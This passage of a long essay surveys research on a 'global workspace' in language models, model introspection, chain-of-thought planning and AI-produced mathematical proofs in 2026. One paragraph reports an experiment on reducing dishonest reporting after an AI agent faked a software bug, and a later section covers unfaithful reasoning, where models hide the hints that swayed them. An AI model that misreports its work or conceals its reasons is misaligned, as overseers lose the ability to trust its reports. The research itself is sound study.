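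Anthropic published Dehaene and Naccache's comments with two other responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one of those two, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI, separate three claims. The weakest is that some of a model's representations are especially accessible, and they think the evidence for this is strong. They are less sure of the second, that these representations form a single stream in which the present contents help determine what enters next, because representations used for arithmetic and for poetry might be accessible for different reasons. The strongest claim is that the model has a workspace as the theory describes it, which would also require specialised modules for the workspace to connect. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found such modules.

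The other response is from Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how language models work internally. He and two junior researchers repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. Swapping words in J-space had a weak effect on the model's reports, and telling the model to hold a concept in mind worked moderately well. The translation experiments succeeded, but the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed. Nanda thinks these failures could be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model.

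Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might work out "France" and then "Paris", or it might combine a general idea of Frenchness with the idea of a capital city, without taking two steps. In Nanda's results for two-step questions in Qwen, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate one, so those swaps are poor evidence of two steps. He thinks the timing of the effects in Claude rules out the second explanation for that model. He accepts that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, but doesn't say whether it should be called a "global workspace".

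The consciousness researcher Erik Hoel is much harsher in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. He argues that the lens measures how easily a model can report something, and that a model would naturally also use such information in reasoning. What the researchers call ignition may just be the model settling on one interpretation of an ambiguous input. Hoel also objects that they exclude the last layers, where J-space mostly predicts the next token. The researchers admit that they drew this boundary partly after seeing the results.

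A measure built from reports can't independently test a theory that equates consciousness with reportability. But a model can reason with information that isn't reportable. Claude, for example, uses a line length to place a line break even though the length isn't in J-space. Swapping "Spanish" also changed the author Claude names but left its Spanish prose alone, which the lens didn't guarantee. These results are informative about the model whether or not they have anything to do with consciousness.

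Hoel also cites an early outside analysis of open models that didn't find the sharp division into early, middle and late layers seen in Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues say that the change between these groups is more gradual in some models, and that showing only some of the layers makes it look sharper. Nanda found overlapping bands in Qwen. The three-part layout is therefore probably not a general feature of language models, but a shared store can work without sharp boundaries between layers.

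Another experiment links what a model is ready to say to what it does. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to give a thoughtful answer about its principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask. They then tested it without interruptions on 27 cases in which an AI agent had faked a software bug and the model had to report on the work. Its dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-space directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised the score to 0.22. Nanda liked the technique but thought other theories could have inspired it.

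### What a model can report about its own workings

A model can have an accessible store of information without being able to explain its own processing. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. One estimates the rough size of the answer, and the other computes the last digit, which is 5 when the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude instead described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

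The explanation is a good description of how people add, and Claude had read many such descriptions. The students who said they had named Tide because their mothers used it made a similar mistake. Claude's explanation doesn't rule out that it had some access to what happened during the sum, since it could have had access to the numbers and the answer but not the method.

Another way to test self-access is to change a model's activity and ask whether it can tell. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers recorded Claude's activity on a prompt in capital letters, subtracted its activity on an ordinary prompt, and added the difference while the model was doing something else. They had told it that they might inject a "thought". Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named injected concepts about 20% of the time with the best settings found. Other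 models did so less often. The successes are impressive because the model reported the change before its own text could have given it a clue, but the ability is unreliable.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) ran a similar test with 500 concepts on Gemma3-27B, one of Google's open models. For 258 of the concepts, the model reported an injection in fewer than 32% of trials. A model might be able to name a concept it wouldn't have reported unprompted, so the study also tested naming separately from noticing, by starting the model's reply with a statement that it had detected something.

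A model's denials can be misleading too. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model almost always denied that anyone had injected a concept, although its internal activity contained a clear sign of the injection, which faded in the last layers. When they gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9% of injections, up from 0.3%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The model still often named the wrong concept. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts they had injected, while perfect answers would carry about 3.17 bits if all nine were equally common.

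J-space appears to play a part in this kind of report. When Gurnee and colleagues injected J-space directions, Sonnet 4.5 named the concept in 54% of trials. The rate fell to 9% when they disabled the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that best carry J-space content from one token to another. Disabling random heads didn't lower it.

Sonnet 4.5 also shows weak signs of self-monitoring. When it was told not to think about a concept and the concept appeared in J-space anyway, the word "damn" also appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% before its training as an assistant. The word never appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. This looks like a reaction to failure, but the instruction itself may have brought up the word, and the researchers haven't ruled that out.

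Even information in J-space may not appear in the written answer. When the researchers made Claude begin an answer by choosing the option it had earlier rejected, "BUT" appeared strongly in J-space. Claude still argued for that option in 88% of cases.

Claude's descriptions of its own experience need similar caution. With J-space partly suppressed, Claude wrote about its "stream of consciousness" in a flat, mechanical style, but it also wrote that way about how a person feels on opening a letter from someone they haven't heard from in years. J-space evidently helps Claude write about anyone's experience, so the change in style doesn't show that Claude's account of itself is accurate.

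### Is the whole model the unconscious part?

Much of what Claude does, including breaking lines and continuing a Spanish passage in Spanish, resembles the way people assemble speech unconsciously. But when Claude searches for a famous Spanish author, it uses the name of the language much as a person uses a fact she is aware of. The evidence is strongest for Anthropic's models and patchier for open ones, but it is enough to reject the idea that a model producing text one token at a time can't do this kind of processing.

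It also complicates the suggestion that a forward pass corresponds to the assembly of speech and the written text to inner speech. Part of a forward pass works somewhat like silent inner speech, since the model can use the word "spider" without writing it. But this silent work lasts for only a limited number of steps, and the model often can't describe how it was done. A person who plans a holiday holds the goal in mind, compares routes over several minutes and can usually explain why she rejected one. These experiments don't show Claude doing all of that in J-space, and for a plan of that length the model has to write.

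## Whether written reasoning does the work of conscious planning

A model has to write out a long plan because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. The model can do many calculations in parallel within a layer, but a calculation that needs the result of another has to wait for a later layer, so the number of layers limits how many steps it can do in sequence. Claude Opus 4.5 completed three steps of a sum within a forward pass, far fewer than a long plan could require.

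When the model writes an intermediate result, the new token enters at the first layer on the next pass, and the model can use all its layers again to work on it. The number of sequential steps therefore depends on how much the model writes.

### What writing makes computable

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out which problems a model can solve, for inputs of any length n in tokens, if it writes a certain number of tokens before answering.

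| Tokens written first | With a 1,000-token input | What the model can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems that split into a fixed number of parallel rounds |
| Proportional to log n | About 10 | Slightly more at best |
| Proportional to n | About 1,000 | Also any task for a machine with a fixed number of internal states, such as tracking five cups |
| Proportional to a power of n | A million for n² | Taking all powers together, exactly the problems that a computer solves in polynomial time |

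Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, which is the usual rough standard for a practical method. A million forward passes would still take a great deal of computation.

The results about what writing adds apply to an idealised model. Its attention gives equal weight to each token it picks and ignores the rest, and one standard operation takes a slightly more general form. Its internal numbers also become more precise as the text grows. The claim that a model can't track five cups without writing depends on an unproved conjecture that most experts believe.

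Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a similar result for models that calculate with a fixed number of digits, which is closer to real hardware. They treat a problem as a circuit of gates that each compute "and", "or" or "not". A model that writes T tokens can do the work of a circuit with about T gates by writing the output of one gate at a time and reading back the earlier outputs. Their proof allows a different model for each input length. Both proofs show that the right parameters exist, but not that training would find them.

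What the model writes also matters. In an early experiment that Li and colleagues discuss, a model that wrote a row of dots as long as the reasoning did no better than when it answered at once, because dots carry no intermediate results forward. Some newer models solve more maths problems after such filler, perhaps because the extra positions allow more parallel computation.

### Five cups

Suppose five cups, labelled A to E, stand in a row, and someone swaps two of them at a time. A model could write down the whole row after each swap:

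| Places swapped | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 3 and 4 | B E D C A |
| 1 and 5 | A E D C B |

Each line depends only on the line above it and the next swap, so the hundredth swap is no harder than the first.

Without writing, the obvious method would need at least one layer per swap. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that models trained on puzzles like this learn to combine neighbouring moves, which is faster. The first two swaps together move the cup in place 1 to place 5, the cup in place 2 to place 1, and the cup in place 5 to place 2. The last two exchange the cups in places 3 and 4, and those in places 1 and 5. Combining these two results gives the final row in two rounds instead of four. Each extra round doubles the number of swaps covered, so ten rounds could handle 1,024.

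A fixed number of layers can therefore handle much longer problems than it first appears, though still not every length if the conjecture is right. Other calculations don't seem to allow this shortcut. For example, starting with 5 and repeatedly squaring and taking the remainder after dividing by 23 gives 5, 2, 4, 16, 3, 9. With a large enough divisor, the only known practical way to get the thousandth number in a series like this is to calculate the ones before it.

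In practice, models that weren't trained specifically on swaps fail long before they run out of layers. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) tested 25 open models on a version with four boxes, where a random guess is right 4% of the time. With written steps, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 99.7% of the 24-swap problems. When it had to answer at once, it got 58% right with two swaps and did no better than chance with four or more. The larger Gemma 4 26B did somewhat better in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), though it only had to locate one object out of three to five. It was always right after one swap, 88–94% of the time after two, and 40–75% after three or four.

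Four boxes are an easy case in theory, because a fixed number of rounds is enough for any number of swaps. The proofs don't rule out solving the problem in one pass, so Qwen3 must have lacked the method. Li and colleagues trained small models specifically on sequences of rearrangements of five cups. Without written steps, most of the models still guessed, getting about 20% right, while the ones that wrote the intermediate rows did well.

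### How training rewards checking

A model that can write out steps won't necessarily write useful ones. Reinforcement learning encourages useful steps by rewarding chains of thought that end in a right answer, so nobody has to specify which steps are useful.

In an invented example, a model checks its work in 20 of 100 attempts. It is right 60% of the time when it checks and 30% when it doesn't, so 12 of its 36 right answers involve checking. If training teaches the model to imitate its successful attempts, it will then check a third of the time. If the success rates stay the same, the next two rounds raise this to a half and then to two-thirds. Real training methods are more complicated, but they also tend to increase checking. The model has to check occasionally to begin with, and its pre-training text contains plenty of people's written corrections for it to learn from.

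Backtracking can spread in the same way. In a block-stacking puzzle, one move may make a later one impossible, so a chain of thought that backs up from a dead end is more likely to succeed. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) gives this need to recover as one reason ordinary language models failed on such puzzles. Planning suits reinforcement learning because a program can check every plan exactly.

Subgoals help too. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often puts every block on the table first and then builds the stacks it needs. This wastes moves when part of a stack is already right, but it splits a difficult problem into two easy ones.

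A weakness of rewarding right answers is that a model can receive the reward when its chain of thought is false, or even irrelevant.

### Stacking blocks

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known planning test for language models. In its main task, a hand moves coloured blocks one at a time and can only pick up a block with nothing on top of it. In one problem, yellow is on orange, red is on blue, and the goal is to have orange on red. The shortest plan is to move yellow to the table, then stack orange on red. GPT-4 also moved red to the table first, which was unnecessary, but its plan was still valid.

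A model might solve such problems without planning, because the internet contains many solved block puzzles and it is common knowledge that you clear the top of a pile first. PlanBench therefore includes versions that replace the names of the objects and actions with misleading words, such as "attack" for "pick up", or with random strings. The rules stay the same, so the change doesn't affect an ordinary planning program. If a model's score collapses, the model was probably relying on the familiar words. A smaller drop is harder to interpret, since people would also find the renamed puzzle more confusing.

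In early tests, InstructGPT-3 solved 6.8% of the 600 ordinary problems and GPT-4 solved 34.3%. By September 2024 the best model without special training in reasoning, Llama 3.1 405B, had reached 62.6%, but no model of this kind solved even 5% of the disguised problems. GPT-4 solved only 10% of them even when the prompt explained what each disguised word meant.

OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, changed this. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) found that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of those with misleading words and 37.3% of those with random strings. But it solved only 23.6% of the longer ordinary problems, whose shortest plan took at least 20 steps. Given 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognised 27 as impossible and produced a full but useless plan for 54.

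The next reasoning models did far better on much harder problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 newly generated tasks in eight kinds of puzzle, including block problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran Scorpion Maidu, a planning program that won a track of the 2023 international competition, for up to 30 minutes per task.

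| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps. This makes LeCun's claim that language models can't plan very hard to defend, at least for puzzles with clear rules. The planning program still takes far less compute to run.

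Gemini's chains of thought show that, despite the disguise, it often recognised four of the eight puzzles from their structure, including Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a grid. But recognition doesn't seem to explain its score. When random strings replaced ordinary names, the number of tasks it solved fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 on the four puzzles it often recognised and from 141 to 134 on the four it never recognised. It also wrote much more on the disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens.

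Some recent scores are lower. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of PlanBench's disguised block problems without help, while GPT-5.4 solved 33.3%. Another model graded the plans, which adds some error, but far too little to explain the gap. GPT-5.4 also averaged only 28% over four PlanBench tasks, while the smaller and older GPT-5 mini averaged 77%. It seems more plausible that GPT-5.4 wrote less reasoning before it answered than that OpenAI's newer model was so much worse at planning.

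Written reasoning helps with some parts of planning more than others. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave small open models eight kinds of question about plans. Chains of thought and larger models improved answers about whether an action was possible and what it would change. They helped much less with whether a situation could ever be reached, or which facts had to become true at some point in every successful plan. Those questions require considering all the possible routes, not just following one carefully. Even a system of files for listing dead ends and unexplored options didn't solve the problem. The largest of these models had 27 billion parameters, so the best commercial models may have less trouble.

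### Is the text a conscious plan?

A chain of thought can contain all the parts of conscious planning, such as a restatement of the goal, attempts at two routes and an explanation of why one fails. The closest human comparison is probably planning on paper, since the text doesn't fade and can hold far more than a person's working memory.

A text could look like this and still have little to do with the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes several requirements that a chain of thought must meet to reflect how the model reached its answer. The chain is necessary if changing it changes the answer, and complete if it captures everything in the prompt that affected the answer.

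Xin tested whether the written steps are necessary by altering one line of the model's working. In the cup example, suppose the row after the second swap reads E B C D A instead of B E C D A. A model that relies on the text will finish with A B D C E, while a model that has worked out the answer separately will still give A E D C B. On the four-box problems, the smallest Qwen3 models' answers followed the altered line only 16–18% of the time, mostly because these models couldn't track the swaps at all. The trained 14-billion-parameter model's answers followed it 99.6% of the time.

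For problems like these, then, the models' answers depend on the written reasoning. The models also relied on it too heavily. None returned to the correct sequence in more than 6% of cases, even though the original swaps were still in the prompt. A person keeping notes might also rely on the last line, but could look back if the result seemed odd. Xin had switched off the models' longer reasoning mode, which might have caught more of the errors.

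On other tasks the text matters less. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of reasoning short or inserted mistakes into them, and found that larger models often depended less on the chains. This needn't conflict with Xin's results. A larger model can do more in a single pass, so it can do without some of the steps a smaller model has to write out, but no model Xin tested could follow four swaps without writing. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes evidence that some models keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. In those cases the written reasoning is more like a justification that someone gives after deciding.

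Researchers test whether a chain of thought is complete by putting a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model then switches to B, the hint evidently affected it, and a complete chain of thought would mention the hint. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models mentioned using such hints less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models, although it used only one kind of hint.

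People would fail this test too. The shoppers who chose the stockings on the right never mentioned their position, but we don't conclude that shoppers can't plan. A hint can influence a model's answer within one pass, without any written step, but the model can't easily work out where the cups are after 24 swaps without writing out the steps. A chain of thought can therefore serve much of the function of a conscious plan without reliably showing the model's reasons.

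### Reasoning without words

If writing helps because it sends results back to the first layer, the results might not need to be words. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) tested this with a method called latent lookahead. Normally, only the chosen token goes back in as the next input, but in latent lookahead the model's final activity goes back in instead. The model repeats this several times before it chooses a token, and it is trained to use these extra steps to predict later tokens.

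Sudoku shows why this could help. The first blank might allow either 1 or 3. If a later blank can only be 3, the first must be 1, but a model that has to fill in the first blank immediately may guess wrong. The internal states can represent both options until the later blank rules out 3 for the first.

The researchers trained small two-layer models from scratch and measured how often they gave the right answer:

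| Task | Ordinary model | With latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| Finding which point a network leads to | 80.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 21.5% |

An ordinary model with 32 layers scored only 80% on the small Sudoku, so adding layers didn't give the same benefit. Meaningless "pause" tokens gave no improvement on the large Sudoku. However, when the researchers added latent lookahead to existing language models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, the results on maths and logic were mixed and overall no better than with ordinary training. Other researchers had already trained models to replace written reasoning with internal states, or to run the same layers repeatedly, so the idea doesn't depend on this one method. So far, though, written reasoning has produced much stronger results.

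These experiments suggest that words aren't essential for looking ahead, which fits the evidence that some people with severe aphasia can still play chess. A model does need a way to use one result in the next step, and language is one way to do that. But a model that planned entirely in internal states would no longer produce a plan that people could read. It would meet the definition of conscious planning only if it could also describe those states accurately.

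### Is it only more token generation?

A sceptic can accept all these scores and still object that a chain of thought is only a longer run of the same automatic process, because the model generates each token in it the same way as any other token.

Each step of token generation is simple, but the whole process can still do complex work, because what a process can do depends on how its steps connect as well as on what each one does. In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, the model imitates a Turing machine, an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols along a tape. Each of the machine's steps is trivial, yet with enough of them it can run any program. Similarly, by writing out twenty-four easy swaps in order, a model solved a problem that it couldn't solve in one go.

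Human deliberation may also be made up of automatic steps. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 on paper deliberately follows a method, but "four sevens are twenty-eight" simply comes to mind. Raemon noticed the same thing when he solved the bat-and-ball problem with algebra. If automatic steps could never add up to deliberation, his algebra wouldn't count as deliberation either. Introspective reports like his are weak evidence, but the sceptic still needs a reason to believe that human deliberation involves something that isn't automatic. The fact that a model generates tokens doesn't provide one.

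A better objection is that people direct their own planning more than models do. A person planning a holiday usually chose the goal herself, and she can decide that the trip is a bad idea. A model's goal normally comes from the prompt, and planning tests measure only whether the model reaches it. The person can also leave the plan and return to it days later with new information, whereas a model's chain of thought ends with its answer unless a program saves the text and runs the model again.

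## What language models have discovered, and what they have failed to invent

People who set a planning test usually know that it has a solution. An open research problem also gives a model a goal, but nobody knows how to reach it, or whether it can be reached. In February 2025 Cole Wyeth could say that language models had never proved a theorem anyone cared about. Between May and November 2026 they solved several of the most famous problems in mathematics. They have also failed to invent some things that researchers asked them to invent.

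### Points one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a flat surface. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a large square grid gives nearly 2n. Erdős found a grid that does slightly better, and conjectured that no arrangement could improve on it by much. The largest possible number would then be n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks towards zero as n grows.

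In May OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this. As the blog Computational Complexity (2026) states the theorem, there are larger and larger sets of points with at least

n^(1+ε) unit distances,

where ε is a fixed number above zero that doesn't shrink. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin showed that ε can be 0.014, according to Summarised Essays' *An OpenAI Model Has Disproved a Central Conjecture in Discrete Geometry* (2026). That is a tiny gain. Ignoring constant factors, n^0.014 reaches 2 only when n is about 3 × 10²¹, so nobody was going to notice it by drawing examples.

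Erdős had chosen the problem, and Lijie Chen ran the model on it. Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof, as did outside mathematicians including Noga Alon and Tim Gowers. The paper lists OpenAI as its only author.

The disproof of Erdős's conjecture used known mathematical tools, but applying them to this problem seems to have been new, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Several experts thought a proof would have been more valuable, because such proofs usually need insights that mathematicians can use elsewhere. Still, Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt called the disproof the first result produced autonomously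 by an AI that he found exciting in itself.

### A rule that nothing can undo

The Jacobian conjecture is about rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One such rule turns (x, y) into (x, y + x²). A second rule, which turns (x, y) into (x, y − x²), undoes it.

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule stretches or squeezes space near each point. In the example it is 1 everywhere. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the rule has an inverse near each point. The conjecture, from 1939, was that such a rule always has a single inverse of the same kind that works everywhere.

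A single rule that has a constant determinant and sends two different points to the same place is enough to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. Such a rule is very hard to find but easy to check, by calculating the determinant and then putting in both points. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao thought it highly unlikely that brute force could have found the counterexample that appeared that month.

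Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, obtained the disproof from Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* says that Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem. Several independent mathematicians have verified the disproof. It applies to lists of three or more numbers, but the two-number version remains open.

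In this case, a person supplied little besides the problem. But a counterexample can settle a question without teaching anyone much, so some mathematicians wondered over the summer whether models were good only at this kind of result.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to dismiss in that way. Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859 about the zeta function, which takes complex numbers, each with a real and an imaginary part. The function's interesting zeros all have real parts between 0 and 1, and he conjectured that these real parts are all exactly ½.

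The zeros matter because their real parts limit the error in the standard estimate of how many primes there are below x. If no zero has a real part above θ, the error is at most roughly x^θ. There are about 280 trillion primes below 10¹⁶. The estimate could be off by about 100 trillion, roughly a third of the total, if θ = 7/8, but by only about 100 million if θ = ½.

Models reached the proof in stages. Before August, a member of Anthropic's staff told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude failed, but improved a longstanding lower bound on the share of zeros that obey the hypothesis (Anthropic, *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, 2026). On 6 October, OpenAI published a model's proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Until then, mathematicians had been able to rule out zeros only in a thin sliver at the edge of the strip, and the sliver narrows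 as you go up (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026).

On 20 November Alpöge released a full proof that he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from his note on how they divided the work. Alpöge had directed their work towards combining two very different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the right place to try this on the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

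He gives one example of what Claude added. In the 20th century Sergei Stepanov proved an easier analogue of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. His argument relies on multiplicity. The polynomial (x − 3)², for instance, has a double zero at x = 3, which you can detect by differentiating. Whole numbers can't be differentiated in the ordinary way, so the argument doesn't carry over. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another. They would chain many lifts together, each supplying a small part of what multiplicity provides in Stepanov's argument. Claude suggested using about √X lifts for a sum of length X, so a sum of a million terms would need about a thousand. Alpöge expected that suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians.

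He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Volunteers checked it within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two tools confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Lean's main library, and not an easier statement that resembles it. Several independent programs then accepted the proof, including two that come with their own proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

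The proof is correct, but hardly anyone can explain it. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Rubinstein (2026) wrote a 265-page guide for human readers, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it fully proves.

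### Hundreds of problems at once

OpenAI's release of 6 October gives a better idea of how often models fail than three famous successes do, because Leech and colleagues report how many problems the model tried. It attempted about 4,000 open problems, and OpenAI published papers on 372 of them, or 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, about 6% of everything the model tried. In another 27%, the model had solved special cases. The company soon withdrew three of the proofs, and 14 others needed repairs, which isn't unusual for new mathematics.

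The model failed nine times out of ten, but on problems that specialists had also failed to solve. Its successes took about three hours on average with the computing available to an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscriber, and most came from a single prompt.

Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers mention them. AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had resolved 32 of the top 100 since May, more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025. The most resolved in any earlier year was four.

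| Rank of problem | Resolved 1975–2025 | Resolved since May 2026 | Increase in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 96 times |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 39 times |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 57 times |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 47 times |

The top rows don't look much worse than the bottom one, so models can apparently solve more than just neglected problems. The labs may, however, have put extra effort into the most famous ones.

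Binder also tested the idea that models are mainly good at counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, explicit counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results people had found over the previous decade. Disproofs of every kind made up a third of both groups. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share of counterexamples, 21%, in the October release. The idea was reasonable in August, after the unit distance and Jacobian results, but there was too little evidence then to confirm it.

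The cost is also low. For nine problems with usable data, Binder estimates that computing a solution cost $110 on average, though this figure is very uncertain and leaves out failed attempts. If those cost about as much, and one attempt in eleven succeeds, the cost is closer to $1,200 per result, still far less than a mathematician's salary for the several months Binder assumes a person would need. Some solutions cost far more. The September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for moving fluids, cost about $2.7 million.

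On problems that somebody else has stated precisely, then, the argument that language models can't innovate has lost.

### Who chooses the problems

People had posed nearly all these problems, and OpenAI gave its model a list to work through. Binder's ranking can include only problems that people posed, because a problem gets onto it only after mathematicians have written about it many times.

Stating a good problem takes work too. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, found some of them ambiguous and had to decide on the most sensible version (Quanta Magazine, 2026). He hoped that modern techniques would solve the easier ones and leave a core that shows where our knowledge ends. A model that solves a problem from his site starts from his work. METR makes a similar point about discoveries that seem to need no expertise. Even if the prompt is a single generic sentence,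 experts may have chosen the problem, trained the model or checked the answer.

Claude's first attempt at the Riemann hypothesis is a partial exception. Jarred Sumner, who prompted it, isn't a mathematician and left the mathematical choices to Claude. Claude improved a related bound that he hadn't asked about. But number theorists had been improving that bound for decades, so the problem Claude turned to was already well known in the field.

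Models can also rank problems. Leech and colleagues mention a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as judged by AI systems. The October release covered 90 of them. Ranking problems is closer to having taste in them, though a model could produce such a list by repeating what mathematicians have written about them.

None of this shows that models can't choose good problems. The labs wanted results that would impress people, and solving a famous conjecture does that better than answering an unfamiliar question, even a deep one. Many human mathematicians also got their first problem from a supervisor. So far there is very little evidence either way.

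### Known tools and new ideas

Ruthenis defines generality as forming and using new concepts, and might accept all of Binder's numbers but still ask whether any of the solutions contains a new concept. The evidence on this in the October papers is mixed.

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised one of his own methods in two solutions by OpenAI's model. The method replaces a manifold, a kind of curved space, with an object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. Sauer writes that the two problems "could not be farther apart", and he called the solutions deeply creative. The model's contribution was to find where a known method would work. By his account, mathematicians also spend much of their time this way, and are said to have only a few tricks, which they use again and again.

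Sometimes the model found a way around an obstacle. In 1970 mathematicians finished proving that no method can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question about fractions stayed open because the natural approach required a certain type of formula to pick out the whole numbers from among the fractions, and nobody could find one. According to Leech and colleagues, the model's proof that no method exists for fractions doesn't use such a formula. It relies on two other new results from the same release.

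The originality of the proof about zeros above 7/8 is more disputed. The proof contains a new sieve, a technique for estimating how many numbers are left after removing those with certain divisors. But the paper presents its main contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, and one reader described what was original as "nothing much". The number theorist Frank Calegari was struck that nobody had imagined proving so strong a result without proving the whole hypothesis. At least one follow-up and four other papers in the release have already built on the proof. If other people keep using a technique, it was probably a worthwhile idea, even if it combines existing methods.

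Claude's chain of √X theta lifts is the best candidate for a new concept so far. Theta lifts were already familiar, and Alpöge had led the way to them. But the chain grows with the problem, so that its links together stand in for multiplicity, and this seems to be more than filling in the blanks of a stored procedure. How much more will depend on what mathematicians can extract from the proof. Tao said in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between distant areas. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains either.

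Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had already warned about this gap in September. In their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can now solve major problems. They object to using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only a proxy for the understanding that mathematicians want.

The proxy used to work well, because a person who solved a hard problem normally had to understand it and could then teach others. Now there is a proof, in 17 million lines of Lean, that people don't yet understand. This is a good reason to worry about mathematics as a profession, but a weaker reason to doubt the model. People's failure to understand the proof so far doesn't show that it contains no new ideas or that Claude used none. Claude might have formed a useful concept that nobody has yet found in the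 code and named.

### A training method the models didn't find

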